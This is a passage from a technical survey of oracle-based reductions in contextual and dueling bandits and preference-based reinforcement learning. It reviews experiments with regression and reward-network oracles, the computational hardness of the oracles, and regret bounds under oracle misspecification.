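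*Practical Contextual Bandits with Regression Oracles* (2018) introduced one such algorithm, RegCB, and tested it on 18 datasets with linear models and boosted regression trees. The paper also trained each oracle on the full training set with the rewards of all actions visible. This baseline helps separate the limits of the learner from the effect of seeing only the chosen action's reward.

Bietti, Agarwal and Langford (2018), in *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off*, ran a much larger comparison on more than 500 classification datasets, which they turned into decision problems by hiding the loss of every action except the chosen one. They used only linear predictors and trained them with simple online gradient updates instead of the exact solutions that the theory typically requires. They compared the average loss of the chosen actions with that of a learner that saw every loss.

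RegCB performed best overall. It computes a range of plausible losses for each action and picks the action whose range starts lowest. A greedy method, which always picks the action with the lowest predicted loss, came a surprisingly close second. On 330 held-out datasets, under the loss scaling that usually worked best, RegCB had only seven more statistically significant wins than defeats against the greedy method. The greedy method had 54 more such wins than defeats against ε-greedy, which sometimes picks an action at random.

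These results show that gradient updates can work well in place of exact oracles when the model is linear, which makes squared loss convex, but they don't show this for neural networks. The greedy method's success suggests that many of the tasks needed little deliberate exploration. Bietti and colleagues suggest that varied contexts led the greedy method to try different actions anyway. But when they tuned every method separately on each dataset, one that explored deliberately beat the greedy method by a margin of 93 datasets.

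Deb and colleagues used neural networks with two layers and 100 hidden units as the oracle. They ran two related algorithms, SquareCB with squared loss and FastCB with log loss, on six classification datasets, including images of clothing, measurements of mushrooms and data on forest cover. The learner picked a class for each input and received a reward of 1 if it was correct.

Deb and colleagues made the data harder by changing the mix of classes every 500 rounds, showing more examples of the class on which the algorithm had been least accurate. The baselines were NeuralUCB and NeuralTS, which estimate uncertainty from the network's gradients; EE-Net, which trains a second network to guide exploration; and an ε-greedy method. They tuned the step size of every method and averaged the results over 20 runs. The log-loss version had lower cumulative regret than every baseline on all six datasets,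 and the squared-loss version also performed consistently.

These networks did not satisfy the conditions of Deb and colleagues' logarithmic-regret theorem, and the coin-flip calculation contradicts that theorem anyway. The networks were far too narrow, and the main experiments left out the random perturbation of the output. Adding the perturbation made little difference in a separate comparison over ten runs. Deb and colleagues acknowledge that the version without it has no guarantee and might fail on a specially constructed problem.

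The experiments therefore support the design method more than the theorem. An ordinary small network worked well inside a reduction, even when the mix of data changed in response to its mistakes. But only the class frequencies changed, while the correct label for each input stayed the same, so the change was far milder than the arbitrary sequences in the oracle's definition. The results are given as cumulative regret, not as the network's prediction error.

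### Exploration with language-model reward networks

Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, tested exploration with reward networks built on a language model. For each prompt, Google's small Gemini Nano model wrote 100 candidate answers, and the algorithm chose two to compare. The reward network passed the frozen language model's final internal features through two trainable layers of 128 units.

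A simulator replaced the human judges. It was a larger reward model, built on Gemini Pro and trained on human comparisons, and it drew each result from the Bradley-Terry model. After every 32 comparisons, the reward network took gradient steps on batches drawn from the most recent 3,200. Dwaracherla and colleagues tested four ways to choose the pair:

- Passive exploration draws two answers at random from the language model.
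- Boltzmann exploration favors answers with high predicted rewards.
- Infomax trains ten reward networks and picks the pair on which their predictions differ most.
- Double Thompson sampling picks the favorite answer of one randomly chosen network and then the favorite of another, redrawing if the two are the same.

Each method's score was its win rate. For each of 2,048 unseen prompts, the final reward network picked the best of 100 new answers, and the simulator compared that pick with an ordinary answer from Gemini Nano. Double Thompson sampling had the highest win rate, averaged over five random seeds. Passive exploration needed 30,000 comparisons to reach a win rate that double Thompson sampling reached with about a tenth as many.

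Dwaracherla and colleagues also measured the reward models' prediction error. After 40,000 comparisons, a single network and the set of ten had similar log loss on individual comparisons. The set of ten did much better on joint log loss, which scores the predicted probability of several results together and so tests how well the model represents its uncertainty. This suggests that double Thompson sampling beat Boltzmann exploration by using uncertainty to choose informative pairs, rather than by predicting individual results better. A bound on average squared error does not measure this use of uncertainty.

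On one prompt from the experiment, for example, the simulator preferred one answer over another 57.5% of the time, but the Boltzmann learner ended up predicting the opposite preference. Double Thompson sampling also predicted the wrong preference at times, but its uncertainty range still included the right one, and it later corrected the mistake. An oracle's error is measured only on the pairs that the system shows, so an algorithm that rarely shows an informative pair can have a low measured error and still choose the worse answer.

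Raw loss is also hard to interpret when judgments are noisy, as the simulator's were. When it judged the same pair twice, the results agreed with an average probability of 0.62. If f* is the true preference on a scale from −1 to 1, the probability of agreement is (1 + f*²)/2, so f*² averages 0.24. A perfect predictor would therefore have an average squared loss of 0.76, while one that always predicts an even match would have a loss of 1. With human judges, the minimum achievable loss is unknown, so a developer who observes a loss of 0.80 can't tell how much of it comes from the network's errors.

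Asghari, Chute and colleagues extended this approach to training the whole reward network in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026). They started from Google's nine-billion-weight Gemma model and also trained a policy to write better answers. The judge was again a simulator, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The offline baseline collected all its comparisons from the original model before fitting the reward network. The online algorithms updated the reward network and the policy after every 64 comparisons.

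Asghari and colleagues' best algorithm added 100 small networks that estimate uncertainty. For each prompt, it generated 16 answers and chose for comparison the pair whose result the networks disagreed about most. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, it matched the win rate of offline training with 200,000. At 64 comparisons per update, the main reward network was updated at most about 310 times. Asghari and colleagues report that earlier work on active exploration achieved two- to fivefold gains on a narrower range of prompts. They also predict a 1,000-fold gain at a million comparisons, but they extrapolated this figure from fitted curves.

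This experiment is closer to engineering practice than the theorems about frozen features or exact refitting are. It shows that a large reward network can be useful while it learns from data that its own predictions help to select. But the comparison with offline training does not isolate the effect of the network's accuracy, because the online system also showed answers from an improving policy and chose more informative pairs. Asghari and colleagues report win rates but not the reward network's prediction error, which they could have calculated from the simulator's known probabilities.

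A poor result for the whole system doesn't prove that the oracle failed. In the same study, earlier online methods improved at first and then got much worse as training continued. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to the signal that trains the policy, without changing how the reward network learns.

### Good decisions from a poor oracle

A good result also doesn't prove that the oracle met its condition. Suppose the correct action always has loss 0 and the other has loss 1, but the network always predicts 0.7 and 0.8. With γ = 1,000, SquareCB picks the wrong action with probability 1/(2 + 1,000·0.1), or about 1%. After 10,000 rounds, its regret is only about 98, because the network ranks the actions correctly. Yet the squared distance between the predictions and the truth totals about 4,850 and grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so the theorem's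 bound is too large to be informative.

The experiments differ in how directly they test the oracle assumption:

| Experiment | What served as the oracle | Measured outcome | Oracle's own error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2015 | Linear predictors | Classification error | Measured on the created subproblems |
| Bietti and colleagues | Linear models with online gradient updates | Loss of chosen actions | Not reported separately |
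| Deb and colleagues | Networks with 100 hidden units | Cumulative regret | Not reported |
| Dwaracherla and colleagues | Small networks on a frozen language model | Win rate | Log loss, but not regret against the best function |
| Asghari and colleagues | A fully trained language-model reward network | Win rate | Not reported |

Defenders of reductions can fairly answer that a design method can be useful even if its premise is unverified. These experiments give good reason to build systems this way, and the network results are encouraging because they come from ordinary training at practical sizes. But the experiments are much weaker evidence that the numerical guarantees apply to those systems. The only experiment in the table that measured a reward network's own error used a frozen language model, and it did not compare the network with the best function in its class.

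The defense also leaves open which oracle a designer should assume. Golowich and colleagues observe that almost every new algorithm for one widely studied type of reinforcement learning uses a different set of oracles, some of which are much harder to approximate by gradient descent than others.

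## Whether the oracle removes the hardness or moves it

An algorithm can be oracle-efficient without being efficient, because the definition excludes the oracle's running time. If the oracle solves the whole task, an algorithm that calls it once is oracle-efficient, however hard the task is. The objection to preference-learning reductions is that the intractable step stays inside the oracle, so the efficiency guarantee covers only the easy steps around it.

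Whether an oracle removes the hardness or only moves it depends on how hard the oracle's problem is compared with the original task. An oracle is necessary for a task if any efficient method for the task would yield an efficient method for the oracle's problem. It is sufficient if some algorithm that calls it can do the task efficiently. An oracle that is both is called minimal, and its problem is as hard as the task, up to polynomial factors. If an oracle is sufficient but not necessary, its problem may be harder than the task. If it is necessary but not sufficient, the rest of the algorithm still has to deal with some of the difficulty.

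### One step: good choices contain good predictions

Suppose a system has two answers to every question x, and an unknown rule g(x) determines which is better. The better answer wins a duel with probability ½ + η, so on the scale from −1 to 1 its margin over the worse answer is 2η. Best-response regret in a round is therefore 2η if the worse answer fills both slots, η if it fills one, and zero if it fills neither. If the average regret per round is ε, the worse answer fills a fraction

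w = ε/(2η)

of the slots. With η = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, that is 5%, so an answer from a randomly chosen slot agrees with g(x) 95% of the time.

This turns any low-regret dueling algorithm into a method for learning g from noisy labels. The learner draws independent examples (x, y), where y is the better answer with probability ½ + η, and shows each x to the algorithm. If the algorithm picks two different answers, the learner declares y the winner. If it picks the same answer twice, the learner tosses a fair coin. The algorithm gets exactly the feedback that real duels would give, so its guarantee holds. To predict g for a new question, the learner picks one of the T rounds at random, restores the algorithm to its state at the start of that round, and reports one of the two answers the algorithm would pick. The expected error rate is w.

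Random choices fill half the slots with the worse answer and give an average regret of η. An algorithm with regret well below η must therefore have learned something about g. If g is a hidden parity, learning even that much is intractable under the usual assumption that parities are hard to learn with noise.

Good choices can reveal probabilities as well. Golowich and colleagues give a construction for numerical rewards that also works for duels. Let f(x) be the unknown probability that a yes-or-no label y equals 1, and let the available answers be the guesses 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Guess a beats guess b with probability

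½ + ½·[(b − y)² − (a − y)²].

Averaged over y, the margin of a over b is (b − f(x))² − (a − f(x))², so the guess nearest to f(x) is the best reply to every other guess. That guess is always within 0.05 of f(x), so if the average regret is ε, the guesses shown have an average squared error of at most ε + 0.0025.

Golowich and colleagues also prove the converse for one-step problems with numerical rewards. The learner tries each of K actions, uses regression to predict each action's reward, and picks the action with the highest prediction. If the mean squared error for each action is at most e, the resulting policy's reward is at most 2K√e below that of the best policy. Regression is therefore a minimal oracle for one-step decisions with a moderate number of actions.

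So the charge fails for regression in this setting, because the task already contained the hard prediction problem. However, the argument shows only that good decisions require accurate prediction on independent examples that fit the class, whereas Saha and Krishnamurthy assume an online oracle whose bound holds on every sequence. If the online problem is harder, their method adds that extra difficulty.

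### Three oracles in order of strength

Other preference-based methods use stronger oracles than regression. Some need the exact maximum-likelihood solution. Optimistic methods keep every reward function that fits the data nearly as well as the best one, and judge each answer by the highest score any of these functions gives it.

The facts A, B, C and so on can each be true or false. Each answer stands for a condition such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true." Every complete assignment of truth values defines a candidate reward function, which gives 0 to the conditions the assignment satisfies and 1 to those it violates. A special answer z stands for a condition with no parts, which no assignment can satisfy, so every assignment gives z reward 1. The class also includes the zero reward, which gives 0 to every answer. A single ReLU unit can compute any of these functions. Every duel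 is against a reference answer with reward 0, so answers with reward 1 win 73% of the time and answers with reward 0 win half the time.

Suppose the data contain many duels for each of 1,000 conditions. Each condition won exactly half of its duels, while z won 73%. A regression oracle can predict those frequencies. It can also predict win rates for new conditions from the same source. It marks a part, such as "B is false," if the conditions containing it win more than half their duels on average, because the hidden assignment must then make that part untrue. It predicts a 73% win rate for conditions that consist entirely of marked parts.

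A maximum-likelihood oracle's task is much harder on the same data, because it must return a member of the class. An assignment fits perfectly only if it satisfies all 1,000 conditions, and finding such an assignment whenever one exists is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-hard.

Without the duels that involve z, the zero reward fits the data perfectly, so maximum likelihood becomes easy too. But an optimistic algorithm still needs the highest reward that z could have, given the data. That value is 1 if some assignment satisfies every condition and 0 otherwise, so the algorithm has to solve satisfiability before it can decide whether z is worth showing.

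Optimism requires more than fitting one network because it depends on all the functions that fit the comparisons, including their values on answers absent from the data. A developer could use gradient descent to search for a network that fits the comparisons and gives z a high score. If the search fails, the developer can't tell whether no such network exists or the search missed it. The developer can detect a poor fit on held-out comparisons but may never detect a missed network, because the system then never shows z.

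The problem is much easier for linear rewards and a short list of responses, where the highest plausible score is the estimated score plus a bonus with a simple formula. But some optimistic methods are hard to run even for linear models. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, describe XPO, which adds an exploration bonus to the training objective of direct preference optimization. With linear scores, the original objective is a convex least-squares fit, but the bonus makes it nonconvex. They report that no polynomial-time method is known for minimizing it, even with few possible responses.

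According to Rohatgi and Foster, almost all earlier oracle-efficient methods for the multi-step problem they study also require proper learning, even though improper learning on independent data that fit the class is a weaker requirement. They doubt anyone could show that proper learning is necessary, because the task's output is a policy, which need not have the form of a function in the class.

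The objection therefore applies more strongly to the greedy RLHF guarantees, which require an exact maximizer, than to the regression-based ones. In the example, regression is enough to choose good answers, so exact maximum likelihood adds an NP-hard problem that is not part of the task.

### When there are too many answers to try

The one-step argument allowed running time to grow polynomially with the number of actions. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens. Even with an accurate reward model, finding a response that it scores highly remains a problem.

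Foster and colleagues study this problem with rewards that are linear in fixed features, as when engineers train only the last layer of a network. Fitting the reward is then an ordinary least-squares problem. The algorithm can obtain responses only by sampling from the pretrained base model or from other policies in the class. The computation it needs depends on the coverage C, which is the largest ratio of a response's probability under the best policy to its probability under the base model. If the best policy gives a response probability 0.5 and the base model gives it one in a million, C is at least 500,000.

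Their lower bound uses one prompt with one hidden good response that the base model rarely produces. An algorithm can either search for a policy that favors this response, which takes time exponential in the number of features, or draw about C responses from the base model. If rewards range over an interval of length 1, the temperature β is 0.05 and there are at least 8,000 features, the algorithm needs about 22,000 samples or C samples, whichever is smaller, ignoring a constant factor. It can avoid this bound only by requesting feedback on at least an eighth of all possible responses.

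This difficulty is computational, since the feedback XPO needs is polynomial in the number of features whatever the coverage. Foster and colleagues' algorithm, SpannerSampling, also keeps the feedback polynomial and comes close to the lower bound on samples. It draws many pairs of responses from the base model but requests feedback only when a pair's features differ enough from those already collected, so it can search more widely without using more feedback.

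SpannerSampling then fits the reward by least squares. To produce an answer, it draws responses from the base model and accepts each one with a probability that rises with its estimated reward, ignoring estimates in directions the data do not cover. Each answer takes about C samples. The result depends on this extra sampling. Foster and colleagues prove that no method that explores only with policies from the linear class can be both data-efficient and polynomial-time, even if its running time is allowed to grow polynomially with C.

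They state these results for numerical rewards but note that their main algorithms, which compare two responses at a time, readily extend to preferences. In this setting, the regression oracle is easy to build, but search is hard. A good base model makes the search feasible because pretraining has already made good responses reasonably likely.

### Many steps: prediction is not enough

A robot exploring a building sees camera images, but what happens next depends only on which room it is in and what it does. Theorists model such problems as block Markov decision processes, or block MDPs, which have many possible observations but few hidden states. Each observation determines its hidden state, but the learner doesn't know the decoding function that maps observations to states. The natural oracle is regression from observations. Given labels whose probabilities depend only on the hidden state,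 it learns to predict those probabilities from the observations.

One-step problems are a special case, so this oracle is necessary. Golowich and colleagues show that it is not sufficient for exploration, the task of finding policies that reach every reachable state. Their proof assumes that learning parity with noise is hard. Here, that means finding a hidden subset of bits when the label giving their parity is wrong almost half the time.

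The simplest construction has two steps and two hidden states, 0 and 1. The first state is random. Action 0 keeps the state and action 1 switches it, so an agent that knew its state could always finish in state 0. Each observation contains random bits and one noisy bit. The noisy bit is the parity of the random bits in the hidden subset plus the state, modulo 2, flipped with probability ½ − δ. Each observation also contains an encrypted copy of the state, which determines the state but is useless without the key.

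In regression, the learner has labels that correlate with the state. Adding a label to the noisy bit modulo 2 cancels the state and leaves an ordinary noisy parity example. If δ = 0.01 and labels match the state 75% of the time, the resulting parity bit is wrong 49.5% of the time.

During exploration the agent gets no labels, so it can only compare its two observations. Adding them and correcting for the known action also cancels the state, but it combines the noise from both. The resulting parity bit is wrong 49.98% of the time, and the advantage over chance falls from order δ to order δ². Golowich and colleagues assume that the time needed to learn parities grows faster than any polynomial in 1/δ, so this change can make the problem much harder.

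Random actions reach both states fairly often in this small example, so the full proof uses longer processes. For any fixed exponent k, it constructs a family of block MDPs in which exploration takes at least n^k times as long as regression, where n is the problem's size.

A separate theorem covers learners that receive rewards. If sufficiently secure pseudorandom permutations exist, there are block MDPs in which every algorithm that uses a regression oracle needs exponential time, unless the oracle is exponentially accurate. In these MDPs, all fixed sequences of actions lead to the same distribution of hidden states, so an efficient algorithm can't find an informative label for the oracle to predict.

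The obstacle also applies to learners that see only preferences between whole episodes. Suppose each step's reward is between 0 and 1, and an H-step episode with total reward R₁ beats one with total reward R₂ with probability ½ + (R₁ − R₂)/(2H). A learner that observes rewards could run both episodes and simulate the comparison with a biased coin. An efficient preference-based method would therefore give an efficient reward-based method with the same regression oracle.

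Golowich and colleagues prove that multi-step problems do reduce to regression when transitions are deterministic, or when the available data already cover the states that any policy can reach. Text generation has deterministic transitions, because each new token simply extends the text so far. The separation is more relevant to agents whose actions have uncertain effects, such as a robot on a slippery floor.

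### A minimal oracle for exploration

Rohatgi and Foster call the regression described above one-context regression. Two-context regression instead predicts a label that depends on the hidden states behind two observations. They identify two-context regression as a minimal oracle for exploring block MDPs, under a mild technical condition.

With this oracle, the algorithm can create its own labels. It collects pairs of consecutive observations and labels them 1, then pairs observations with next observations from other episodes and labels those 0. The predicted probability that a pair is real indicates how readily one hidden state leads to the other. If two observations have nearly the same predicted probabilities with every possible predecessor, the algorithm treats them as equivalent and trains a policy to reach observations of that kind.

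Rohatgi and Foster prove that exploration requires this oracle by turning the regression examples (x₁, x₂, y) into a two-step environment. The agent sees x₁ and picks a guess a between 0 and 1. It moves to x₂ with probability 1 − (a − y)² and otherwise reaches a dead end. A policy that reaches a given hidden state as often as possible must therefore guess y accurately whenever x₂ belongs to that state. An exploration algorithm returns such a policy for every hidden state. One-context regression can then learn from x₂ which policy's guess to use.

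A weaker oracle is enough when the learner can reset to an earlier observation and try again, as simulators often allow. The algorithm can fix one observation and action, generate many continuations from that pair and from other starting points, and train a predictor to recognize which continuations came from the pair. The predictor needs only the new observation as input, so one-context regression is enough. This oracle is nearly minimal, since Rohatgi and Foster prove that at least its noiseless version is necessary. Together with the earlier separation, this result is strong evidence that resets reduce the computation exploration requires.

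This conclusion reverses in a slight generalization of block MDPs, where the probability of the next observation can depend on the whole current observation and not just on its hidden state. Rohatgi and Foster consider decoding functions that are linear thresholds, for which a known polynomial-time algorithm solves one-context regression. They prove that if a continuous version of learning with errors is hard, exploration is still intractable even with resets, which means all the hardness lies outside the oracle.

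### What the 2026 results settle

These generalized processes belong to a larger family, low-rank MDPs, in which the probability of a transition is the inner product of d features of the current observation and action with d features of the next observation. Rohatgi and Foster asked in 2025 whether an algorithm could explore low-rank MDPs without resets while relying only on oracles that minimize a loss. The existing algorithm needed a harder min-max oracle, which minimizes the worst case over a set of alternatives.

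*Breaking the Computational Barrier* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) answers a restricted version of this question. Its algorithm fits a model of the environment, adds a bonus for uncertain actions, and uses supervised learning to evaluate policies inside the model. The algorithm assumes known classes for both lists of features, whereas the algorithms behind the 2025 question assume only a class for the current ones. Its supervised-learning oracle must also return a near-best member of its class for any data distribution, a stronger requirement than one-context regression. The algorithm also assumes that the reward is known, while a preference learner has to discover it.

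Huang and colleagues also rank the oracles used in multi-step learning by the cost of the best known way to build each from supervised learning:

- Evaluating a given policy takes about one supervised-learning call per step, with moderate accuracy.
- Finding the best policy for a known model also takes one call per step, but each call must be exponentially more accurate as the number of steps grows. With ten actions and five steps, the permitted error shrinks by a factor of 10¹⁰.
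- Optimistic search over all models that fit the data takes a number of calls exponential in about d².

These are upper bounds, so someone may still find cheaper constructions for the expensive oracles.

*End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions* (Mhammedi, Rakhlin and Okolo, 2026) likewise describes optimistic search over all consistent value functions as intractable even in the linear case. Its algorithm avoids that search for a broad class of linear problems with deterministic transitions. The algorithm runs in polynomial time and needs no learning oracle. If the action set is very large, it needs only a routine that finds the action with the highest linear score. The algorithm removes the hardness in these problems, but the general case with random transitions remains open.

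Neither paper settles whether noisy one-context regression is necessary with resets, or whether a low-rank version of two-context regression is sufficient without them. There is also still no general theory of which oracles interactive learning needs, which is Rohatgi and Foster's broader goal.

Work on multi-step preferences has advanced mainly on the amount of data required. *Human-in-the-loop* (2022) studies a learner that produces two trajectories in each episode and sees only which one the judge prefers. At ICML 2026, Mao, Fan and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Hardness of PbRL*, proved that regret in preference-based reinforcement learning can grow as √T under broad function approximation. For linear MDPs with d features and H steps, their bound is, up to logarithmic factors,

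d·H·√T·max(H^(3/2), 1/κ),

where κ is a constant that depends on the problem. With ten steps, H^(3/2) is about 32, so κ affects the bound only if 1/κ is larger than that.

Mao and colleagues conclude that learning from preferences is not fundamentally less efficient than learning from numerical rewards, but they measure efficiency in interactions with the environment, not computing time. According to Huang and colleagues, algorithms for function classes this general are typically computationally intractable. A regret bound alone therefore doesn't show that a developer could run the method with a neural network.

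### Isolated, relocated or left outside

The table shows how the verdict changes with the task and the oracle. "Few answers" means that the running time may grow polynomially with the number of answers.

| Task | Oracle | Necessary? | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, few answers | Regression on independent data | Yes | Yes |
| One step, few answers | Exact maximum likelihood | Not in general, unless P = NP | Yes, for the greedy RLHF guarantees |
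| One step, few answers | Optimistic search | Not in general, unless P = NP | Yes, in standard optimistic methods |
| One step, exponentially many responses | Regression plus sampling | Regression is | Only with good coverage |
| Exploring block MDPs | One-context regression | Yes | No, under a cryptographic assumption |
| Exploring block MDPs | Two-context regression | Yes, under a mild condition | Yes |
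| Exploring block MDPs with resets | One-context regression | At least the noiseless version | Yes |

When the oracle is minimal, it is fairer to say that a reduction isolates the hardness. The reduction separates a prediction problem that every method must solve from the exploration problem that the theorem handles. The prediction problem stays as hard as it was. For the class of all small networks, both predicting and making good decisions remain intractable under the usual cryptographic assumptions.

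It is fair to say that a method moves the hardness into the oracle when it assumes exact maximum likelihood or optimistic search without showing that the task requires it. Such a method may turn a manageable problem into an NP-hard one and still count as oracle-efficient. The natural next step for these methods is to look for a version of the proof that works with approximate, improper predictions.

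A better reward network cannot solve the whole problem when the oracle is necessary but insufficient. If a base language model almost never produces a good answer, finding one requires a better base model or more sampling. An agent exploring a block MDP needs a richer kind of prediction or an environment it can reset.

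## How much an imperfect oracle costs

No trained reward network will meet an accuracy requirement exactly, so a guarantee's practical usefulness depends on how quickly it weakens as the error grows. Regression-based guarantees weaken gradually, and many proofs that assume an exact maximum-likelihood solution can also work with an approximate one. In both cases, however, a small error in predicted preferences can become a much larger error in rewards or decisions.

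### Regret when some error never goes away

MinMaxDB's regret is at most γ·Reg(T)/4 + 5KT/γ when the oracle's squared errors total at most Reg(T). Suppose they add up to Reg(T) + εT instead, where ε is the oracle error. Choosing the best γ then gives

regret ≤ √(5·K·T·(Reg(T) + εT)) ≤ √(5·K·T·Reg(T)) + T·√(5Kε).

Divided by T, the first term shrinks as the rounds go by, but the second stays at √(5Kε) forever.

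Replacing the constant 5 with 1 simplifies the arithmetic. With ten answers, a million rounds and Reg(T) = 100, the first term is then 0.032 per round. An oracle error of 0.001 alone gives 0.1 per round. The two terms are equal at ε = Reg(T)/T = 0.0001, which means a typical error of half a percentage point in a win probability. The table shows the combined bound per round, with Reg(T) held at 100.

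| Oracle error ε | After 1 million rounds | After 100 million rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.032 | 0.003 |
| 0.0001 | 0.045 | 0.032 |
| 0.001 | 0.105 | 0.100 |
| 0.01 | 0.318 | 0.316 |

With a hundred times as much data, the bound becomes ten times smaller if the oracle is perfect, but only about 5% smaller if ε = 0.001. With the true constant, every entry is 2.2 times as large. The permanent term alone reaches 1, the worst possible regret per round, when ε = 1/(5K), which is 0.02 for K = 10 answers.

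Oracle error can arise because training misses the best function in the class or because the class does not contain the truth. Both enter the bound in the same way. When we compare the oracle's loss with that of a fixed function f, the noise in the outcomes cancels on average, which leaves

Σ(ŷ − f*)² ≤ Reg(T) + Σ(f − f*)²

in expectation. If the best function in the class misses the true preference by 0.03 on a typical pair, it contributes about 0.001 to ε, and any shortfall in training adds to that. Saha and Krishnamurthy point out that their theorem also covers preferences that drift slowly over time, if the oracle can follow them.

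### Tuning for an error nobody knows

These figures assume that the developer accounted for ε when choosing γ. A developer who expects a perfect oracle with Reg(T) = 100 would set γ to 1,414 for a million rounds. If ε is actually 0.001, the bound (with its true constants) is 0.42 per round, compared with 0.23 for the best γ, 426. The gap widens over longer runs because the γ chosen for a perfect oracle grows as √T. For a run of 100 million rounds, that choice gives a bound above 3, which is too large to guarantee anything.

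The best γ for an imperfect oracle levels off at √(20K/ε), about 447 here, so the learner can never stop exploring. Half of its permanent penalty comes from prediction errors and half from showing answers that look worse.

Foster and Rakhlin prove a similar result for their single-action algorithm, SquareCB. If the best function in the class is off by at most e on every question and action, regret increases by order e·√K·T. Here e² corresponds to ε, so the increase is the same, T·√(Kε). Their γ also depends on the error level.

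*Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits* (Foster, Gentile and colleagues, 2021) removes the need to know that level. Its method runs about log T copies of the algorithm (13 for a million rounds), each tuned to a different level of error, and a master algorithm learns which copy to follow. The penalty is the same up to a constant factor, and the other term grows only by a logarithmic factor. The proof covers numerical losses, not duels.

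Their measure of error is also less strict, because it takes the largest error on any available action in each round and then the root-mean-square of those errors over rounds. *Tractable contextual bandits beyond realizability* (2020) uses a similar average, because a single worst-case bound can be arbitrarily large even in fairly benign problems. *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits with Offline Regression Oracles* (2021) describes measures of this kind as averages over contexts that still take the worst case over policies. An average over only the actions shown would be smaller still, but it depends on the learner's choices, so nobody can calculate it before the run.

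### Whether the square root is avoidable

A simple example shows that the penalty must grow as √(Kε) in general. Suppose each question appears once and has one best answer, which is chosen at random in advance and can't be inferred from the question. That answer beats every other by a margin m, and the others are evenly matched. The oracle always predicts an even match.

On average, any learner puts the best answer in only 1/K of the slots, so its regret averages m·(K − 1)/K per round. The prediction is wrong only when exactly one of the two answers shown is the best one. If the learner draws both answers independently from the same distribution, as MinMaxDB does, that happens in at most a fraction 2(K − 1)/K² of rounds. So ε is at most 2m²(K − 1)/K², and eliminating m gives

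regret per round ≥ √((K − 1)·ε/2).

With ten answers and ε = 0.001, this is 0.067, while the upper bound is 0.22. In this example, the best answer wins only 53.7% of its duels. The factor K appears because the learner rarely shows the underrated answer, so a sizable error on it adds little to ε.

When the number of answers K is very large, a bound proportional to √K is useless, and linear structure helps only partly. *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (2019) studies rewards that lie close to a linear function of d features. For linear contextual bandits in which the linear model is wrong by up to e, Foster, Gentile and colleagues report a lower bound on regret that includes a term of order e·√d·T, where T is the number of rounds. *Does Sparsity Help in Learning Misspecified Linear Bandits?* (2023) similarly reports that a number of samples polynomial in d/e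 is enough to find a policy within order e·√d of the best one, but not to bring that gap close to e. With 4,096 features, √d is 64, so a reward model that is wrong by at most 0.01 everywhere could lead to a policy about 0.64 worse than the best one, ignoring constants.

The loss is at most proportional to the squared error when the best answer always leads by at least Δ and the predictions are accurate for every answer, not just for those shown. If a system picks an answer that is worse than the best by m, the predictions must be too high for that answer or too low for the best one, by a combined total of at least m. The squared errors on these two answers then add up to at least m²/2. Since m is at least Δ, the average loss is at most 2/Δ times the average of that sum. If the average is 0.001 and Δ is 0.2, the average loss is at most 0.01, compared with 0.045 without a gap.

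Even with a gap, exploration can cause large regret. Foster and Rakhlin construct a class of at most √(2T) functions with two actions, no noise and a gap of 1/4. Every algorithm has expected regret of at least √T/16 on some problem in that class.

### A near-maximizer of the likelihood is enough

Theorems about maximum-likelihood oracles often assume that the oracle returns the exact maximizer, but the standard argument works under a much weaker assumption. Let L(r) be the average log loss of a reward function r on n independent comparisons, and let r* be the true reward. Suppose the reward class contains N functions, including r*.

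Take one candidate r and divide the probability it gives to the recorded outcomes by the probability under r*. The square root of this ratio has expected value Bⁿ, where B is the average over pairs of

√(p·q) + √((1 − p)(1 − q)),

and p and q are the win probabilities under r and r*. B equals 1 only if the two always agree, and otherwise 1 − B is at least half the average of (p − q)². A wrong candidate is therefore exponentially unlikely to fit the data nearly as well as the truth. By Markov's inequality, applied to all N candidates at once, every r in the class satisfies

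average of (p − q)² ≤ 2·log(N/δ)/n + L(r) − L(r*)

with probability at least 1 − δ.

The inequality holds even if the solver does not find the maximizer. If it returns any r whose average log loss exceeds that of the true reward by at most s, the squared error in probability is at most 2·log(N/δ)/n + s. For networks with 1,000 weights of 32 bits each (N = 2^32,000) and n = ten million comparisons, the first term is about 0.0044. A shortfall of s = 0.001 raises the total to 0.0054, and the square root of that gives a typical error of about seven percentage points.

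Large networks can meet this condition without learning anything useful. If the better answer wins 73% of the time, the true reward has a log loss of about 0.58, and a network can easily do better by memorizing the training comparisons. With a billion 32-bit weights and a million comparisons, the first term is about 44,000. Since a squared error in probability cannot exceed 1, the bound allows any test error, including the high one that Goel and colleagues observed after near-perfect training. The oracle assumption therefore also needs a measure of complexity that explains why training generalizes, which is harder to supply for such networks than optimization.

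How large a shortfall a guarantee allows depends on how its proof uses the solution. The pessimistic method of Zhu and colleagues already allows a shortfall for linear rewards. The logarithmic regret that Wu and colleagues prove for greedy sampling is easier to lose. The statistical error in round t is of order 1/t, so over T rounds these errors add up to about log T, whereas a fixed shortfall s in each round would add up to sT. To keep the logarithmic rate, the solver would have to get closer to the true reward's loss as the data accumulate.

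Optimistic methods need a confidence set, meaning a set of plausible rewards, that contains the true reward. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) analyzes one such method, P-OMLE. Its set contains every reward whose total log-likelihood is within β of the maximum. If the solver's maximum is too low by S, the threshold drops by S and the set gets larger, so the true reward stays inside. The reward part of the regret bound then grows from order √(T·β) to order √(T·(β + S)). If S grows as sT, the bound on average regret per round again keeps a term proportional to √s, however large T gets.

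An error in the optimistic search that follows can do more damage, because it may leave a good policy untried.

### From win probabilities to rewards

Best-response regret is measured on the preference scale, so MinMaxDB can work with win probabilities alone. Other methods need the sizes of reward differences. For example, suppose one action always leads to outcome B, while another leads to A or C with equal chance, and people prefer A to B and B to C. Which action is better depends on whether the reward gap between A and B is larger than the gap between B and C.

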